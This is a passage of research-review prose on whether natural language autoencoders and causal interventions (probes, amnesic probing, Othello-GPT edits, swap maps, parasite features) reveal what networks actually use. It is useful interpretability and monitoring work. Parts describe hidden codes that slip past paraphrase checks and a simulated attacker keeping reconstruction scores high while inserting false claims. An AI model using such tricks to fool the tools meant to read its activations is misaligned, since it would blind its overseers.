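Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether reconstruction can distinguish the original description of an activation from an incorrect one, using a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor turned each description into an activation, which was compared with the real one. The original description came closer in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. When a language model instead altered one claim in the original, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright", the original came closer than the altered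 version in only 60.2% of comparisons. The 95% confidence interval, 47% to 73%, includes the 50% expected by chance.

The angle between the real activation and the reconstruction shows why:

| Change to the description | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false, wording otherwise kept | 0.06° |
| Light rewording, all claims kept | 1.78° |
| Replaced by the description of another conversation | 23.86° |

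On average, harmless rewording worsened reconstruction about 30 times as much as a false claim did. The altered descriptions still identified the right activation among 40 candidates 95% of the time, the same rate as the originals.

This test assumes that the original description is true, but descriptions from these autoencoders contain many false claims. In the false-warm-start experiment, even the normal Qwen autoencoder made plausible claims only 7.6% of the time. If "trademark" was already wrong, replacing it with "copyright" compares two false claims, and even a perfect judge of truth would have no reason to prefer the first. The 60.2% result may therefore understate how well the reconstructor recognises true claims. False originals do not explain the tiny change in angle as easily, because it shows that the reconstructor hardly responded to the altered claim.

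*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found the same lack of response after changing 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from a released Qwen autoencoder. Only about 2.1% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The test probably missed some claims that mattered, since a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test was equally insensitive, the true share of claims that mattered would still be only about 7.5% (2.1% divided by 0.28).

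The problem lies partly in the activations. Dingeto also trained probes on them, and the probes recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general subject. If an activation doesn't contain a detail in a form the verbalizer can read, that detail is probably a guess when it appears in the description.

### Private codes

The swap of "cats" and "dogs" can arise in training without anyone arranging it. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on stories and marketplace scenes generated from templates, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor learned to rely on some false words, because the verbalizer used them consistently enough for the reconstructor to learn what they stood for.

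Dingeto exposed these private codes by giving the same descriptions to a second reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. Changing a coded word worsened the original reconstructor's output in 53% to 89% of cases, but the second reconstructor's in only 8% to 23%. True claims still affected the second reconstructor's output. A paraphrase test could easily miss such a code because a good paraphrase keeps the false meaning. The low rates of hidden communication that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found with paraphrases, and that Denamganaï also found, therefore do not rule out such codes. But Dingeto's codes appeared in very simple artificial settings, and such codes may be rarer in large autoencoders with a good warm start.

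Šekrst and Geld suggest checking an individual claim by editing it and reconstructing the activation again. If the reconstruction barely changes, the score is no evidence for the claim, which remains unverified. If the reconstruction does change, the next step is to add the difference to the model's activation and test whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Judging by Dingeto's audit, most specific claims would fail the first step.

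### Making the content easier to read

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affected the reconstruction. Its reward went up, but an independent audit found no improvement, because the verbalizer had mainly learned to package its sentences differently. In July 2026 Dingeto instead proposed training the target model to keep chosen information easy to decode. The method, called RECAP, adds a second term to the model's usual training loss:

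$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{next word}} + w \cdot \text{loss}_{\text{probe}}(h, y)$$

Here *y* is the chosen content, such as which of 64 words appeared recently in the text. A linear probe predicts *y* from the activation *h*, and *w* sets how much the probe's errors count. The probe and the model train together, so the model learns to store the content in a form that a linear probe can read. Dingeto then evaluates the result with new probes, in case the model has learned an encoding that only the first probe can read.

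In the artificial stories, new verbalizers described the chosen content correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, only 44% of the words a new verbalizer reported were correct, though this was up from 6% without RECAP. A new probe that found the same share of the words was right about 80% of the time. So the information was available in the activation, and most of the verbalizer's remaining errors came from writing the description.

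The probe also helps check the verbalizer. It ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. Dingeto then simulated an attacker who replaced true words in a description with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. This removed about 87% of the drop in score that false words would otherwise have caused. The probe still detected the false claims with an AUROC of 0.952, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

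RECAP loses much of the appeal of natural language autoencoders because somebody has to decide in advance what the model should keep readable. Someone looking for a fault in Claude's training data would not have known to choose "the user is Russian". For words outside the chosen set, the probe was no better at detecting lies than it was without RECAP (0.66 with RECAP, 0.70 without). Even the chosen content may have little to do with how the model works, since the model's behaviour barely changed when Dingeto replaced the activations that stored it.

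## Can changing the activations settle what the network uses?

Even without special training like Dingeto's, networks can keep information that they don't need.

In 2021, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They built training sets in which a property such as verb tense had the same value in every example, so it could not help a model choose an answer. Probes could still decode the property from the trained models. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. In artificial tasks, probes did considerably better than chance even on properties that the researchers had added to the data as random noise.

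Training rewards a network for right answers and doesn't usually penalise it for carrying harmless extra information. So to find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the network behaves differently.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021. For a property with two values, they train a linear probe, take its direction *w* (scaled to length 1), and delete that direction from every activation:

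$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

After the researchers remove one direction, a new probe may find the same property along another, so they repeat the removal until no linear probe does better than always giving the most common label. Then they run the rest of the network on the remaining activations.

Deleting many directions damages a network whatever they encode, so the method needs a control that deletes the same number of random directions. Suppose deleting 100 chosen directions lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%. If deleting 100 random ones lowers it to 62%, almost any deletion of that size would have done about the same damage. If deleting random ones lowers it only to 88%, the network depended on the chosen directions in particular.

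In BERT, deleting information about parts of speech hurt word prediction much more than random deletion did. Deleting information about where phrases begin and end made almost no difference, although probes could decode it well. In general, a property's probing accuracy did not predict how much removing it affected word prediction.

Neither result shows conclusively whether the network uses a particular property. The deleted directions may also carry something else, such as whether a noun is plural, and the random control does not rule this out. A small drop can also mislead, because a nonlinear copy of the property may survive or later layers may compensate for the loss.

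### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Changing a property's value allows a more specific prediction than deleting the property. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, but its predicted moves were almost always legal.

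The researchers first trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes made errors on more than 20% of squares. Probes with a hidden layer made errors on only 1.7%, compared with 26.2% when trained on a randomly initialised copy of the network, so these probes could not work out the board from just any record of the moves. Training had made the board much easier to decode, but the model might still not have used that information.

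The researchers therefore changed the colour of the disc on one square and adjusted the model's activations until the probe's output matched the new board. Then they compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on that board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have memorised what usually follows such a board, so this is strong evidence that it used something like a board to predict moves.

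Later that year, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes were enough if the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. To see why the labels matter, let *m* be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let *t* be +1 when black moves next and −1 when white does. A disc is black when

$$m \times t = +1$$

No weighted sum of *m* and *t* can separate black from white, but a hidden layer can learn to multiply them. If the model stores *m*, the original probes were converting the model's description of the board into the researchers' description. Adding or subtracting a "mine" direction also changed the model's moves, without a nonlinear probe.

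The edits worked before anyone knew which variables the model used. Their success showed that the model used information about the board, but not that it represented squares as black or white.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Researchers can also take the new activations from the network's run on another input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a network that receives two pairs of objects and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does.

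One possible algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then answers "yes" if the results for the left and right pairs are the same. Suppose the base input is "apple, apple, pear, pear", so both pairs match and the answer is "yes". In a second input, called the source, the left pair does not match. Copying only the left pair's result from the source into the base would change the algorithm's answer to "no". If the network runs this algorithm, copying the part of its activation that holds this result should change its answer too. Interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short, is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

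The result for the left pair may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an invertible map *φ* to rewrite the activation in new coordinates, swap the coordinates assigned to the left pair, and convert the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_{\text{left}},\; \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

Distributed alignment search learns *φ* while the network's weights stay fixed. In a network trained on this task, a rotation of the activations matched the algorithm, but groups of neurons did not.

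The map *φ* is trained on the answers the algorithm would give after each swap, so it can learn to produce those answers, just as a probe can learn its task. The debate over how powerful probes should be therefore also applies to maps.

### Any algorithm, given a free enough map

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, a perfect match always exists between a network and any algorithm for its task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

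- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output can result from some activation.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption lets the map identify the input from the activation and look up the value of every variable in the algorithm. The third lets it convert the result of any swap into an activation that produces the required answer. So the map can work like a large lookup table, whatever the network does internally.

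The theorem does not guarantee that such a map can be learned from data. One algorithm the researchers tested only copied the first object before computing the answer, and its swap accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The most flexible map could fit 1,000 training examples of this algorithm almost perfectly, but not 1.28 million.

Maps for other algorithms were worryingly easy to learn. The researchers tested Pythia language models on completing sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the right one of two names. The algorithm first determines the order of the names, then chooses between them. Nonlinear maps reached 100% swap accuracy on randomly initialised models of all four sizes. These models could not do the task, so the theorem does not cover them and the result is purely experimental.

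Another experiment used networks with a known algorithm. Let *a*, *b* and *c* record whether each of three pairs matches. Two algorithms give the same answers:

$$(a \text{ and } b) \text{ or } (b \text{ and } c) \qquad\qquad b \text{ and } (a \text{ or } c)$$

The researchers trained a network to use the first algorithm, storing "*a* and *b*" and "*b* and *c*" in its second layer. When *b* is false, both values are false whatever *a* and *c* are. If a swap then makes *b* true in the second algorithm, the output depends on "*a* or *c*", which can't be recovered from those two values. Linear maps at that layer matched the first algorithm perfectly and the second only about 75% of the time. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost disappeared. A nonlinear map could recover "*a* or *c*" from other traces of the input in the activation, even though the network had not been trained to use it.

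Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the theorem, but it assumes the network stores its variables along straight directions. Researchers disagree about how often this assumption is false. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model with a nonlinear representation of a causal variable, though they accept that some features need several dimensions. Sutter and colleagues cite numbers arranged on a helix and days of the week on a circle as evidence against linearity. In their Pythia experiment, swap accuracy with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training. They found this intuitively appealing but could not justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

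### Trying the map on new names

A map that works like a lookup table should fail on inputs missing from the table. In the main Pythia experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. The researchers repeated the experiment on the largest model, with 410 million parameters, using different names for training and testing. Even complex maps no longer worked on the random network. On the trained network, nonlinear maps still matched the algorithm perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well.

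This is the paper's most useful result for anyone who wants to keep using nonlinear maps, because it separates the trained network from the random one without assuming linearity. Geiger and colleagues similarly argue that generalisation and prediction are the most productive way to approach the question of which maps to allow. But the test is only as strong as the difference between the training and test inputs. A map might learn a rule that works for every name but that the network never uses, just as a probe might learn to count letters.

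### Can a swap work through unused directions?

Linear maps have a problem of their own, which Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described in 2023. A small network, similar to one they used, shows how it arises. For an input *x*, its activation and output are

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x) \qquad\qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only the third unit affects the output in normal use. The first contains *x*, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

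A base input of 1 gives activations (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3). Replacing the base's component along the direction halfway between the first two units with the source's changes the activation to (2, 1, 1). The output is then 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for the source input. Swapping either of the first two units alone would not change the output. Swapping along the direction between them does, because it moves the difference between the inputs from the first unit, which the output ignores, into the second, which the network never activates. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion.

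Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a direction can include parts that later layers ignore and still be the one the network uses. Suppose a network stores *x* as (*x*, *x*) and the output depends only on the first unit. The natural direction for *x* then runs halfway between the two units' axes. Swapping along it turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), the same activations the network produces for an input of 3. The swap is not misleading, even though half of the direction's squared length lies in the ignored unit. They also argued that the verdict depends on the definition of causality. Geiger was an author of both papers.

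Wu and colleagues are right that an ignored component alone does not make a swap suspect. But an important difference between the two examples is that the first swap produces an activation that no input could produce, while the second produces an ordinary one.

### Linking two unrelated features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can create a false connection even between directions the network normally uses. They call the result a parasite feature. Their clearest example is a rule English does not have, in which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are".

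Suppose an activation contains two numbers: gender (−1 for a man, +1 for a woman) and grammatical number, where the model writes "are" if the value is above zero. A man and a woman are both singular, so their activations are (−1, −1) and (+1, −1). A map can replace these coordinates with

$$z_1 = \text{gender} \qquad\qquad z_2 = \text{number} - \text{gender}$$

In the coordinates (gender, number minus gender), the man is (−1, 0) and the woman is (+1, −2). Copying only the woman's gender coordinate into the man's activation gives (+1, 0). Converting back, gender is +1 and number is 0 + 1 = +1, so the model writes "are". Holding "number minus gender" fixed forced the number to change with the gender, which makes it look as if gender controls the verb.

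A rotation could not do this here because it could raise the number by at most 1, from −1 to 0. It could if the two genders were at −2 and +2. The researchers prove that parasite features can arise under certain conditions with linear maps in general, and under stricter conditions with rotations.

They trained maps for this false rule on a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Each map was a rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates. On new test sentences, swaps in most layers strongly shifted the model towards the verb that the false rule required. Testing on held-out data does not solve the problem, because the gender and number directions also work for new sentences.

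That rule is implausible, but a parasite feature can also support a plausible one. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one into the tens column. If a network does the same, replacing that carry with the zero from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the slightly more flexible maps found one that controlled the answer.

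Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two dimensions that this map used. Llama's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting random pairs of dimensions. The model may have compensated for the loss, but this is good evidence that it did not need those dimensions to add. The researchers could also use the same carry signal to change answers by amounts other than ten. This works much like a control task. If a map can also produce changes that have nothing to do with carrying, its success at changing answers by ten is weak evidence that the model uses that signal to carry.

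Plotting the edited activations revealed another warning sign. For grammatical number, which is a real feature, the activations for singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. But for the carry, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer.

### Activations the network would not produce

The false swaps raise the more general question of whether the network could have produced an edited activation itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common intervention methods all pushed activations outside their natural range. This can happen even when an edit combines two natural activations. If the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, taking the first coordinate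 of (1, 0) and the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre.

An edit that pushes activations outside their natural range is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate parts of the network that normally do nothing. In one small example, adding the average difference between two classes changed the network's answer as intended. For one of the two inputs, however, the entire effect came through a unit that was silent for every natural input. The edit's success on that input therefore doesn't show how the network normally distinguishes the classes.

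Their remedy is to add a penalty when training the map, which pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations that have the values the edit is supposed to produce. On artificial data, training with the penalty alone reduced the distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering swap accuracy. The resulting maps also transferred better to classes they had not been trained on. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the distance without hurting accuracy.

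Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden routes. Parasite features are particularly difficult because the model may use the direction that changes the answer when it processes other sentences. In the example above, the edited activation for "the man" is (+1, +1), the same activation that "the women" would produce.

### What the Othello edits add to the probes

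Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. A probe tests only the first condition. The Othello edits also tested the other two, because after the edits the model predicted moves for a board that did not match the game it had received.

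They also avoided the main weakness of distributed alignment search, where success is much less surprising because researchers train the map to make the swaps succeed. The probes were trained on the positions of the discs, not to change the model's moves. If directions found this way change the legal moves correctly on board after board, they very probably have something to do with how the model chooses its moves.

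Even so, to draw conclusions from the edits, we have to assume that the model processes edited activations in the same way as ordinary ones. This is hardest to check for boards that no legal game can reach, because no sequence of legal moves can produce ordinary activations to compare with the edited ones. Yet these boards provide the best evidence that the model isn't relying on memorised games.
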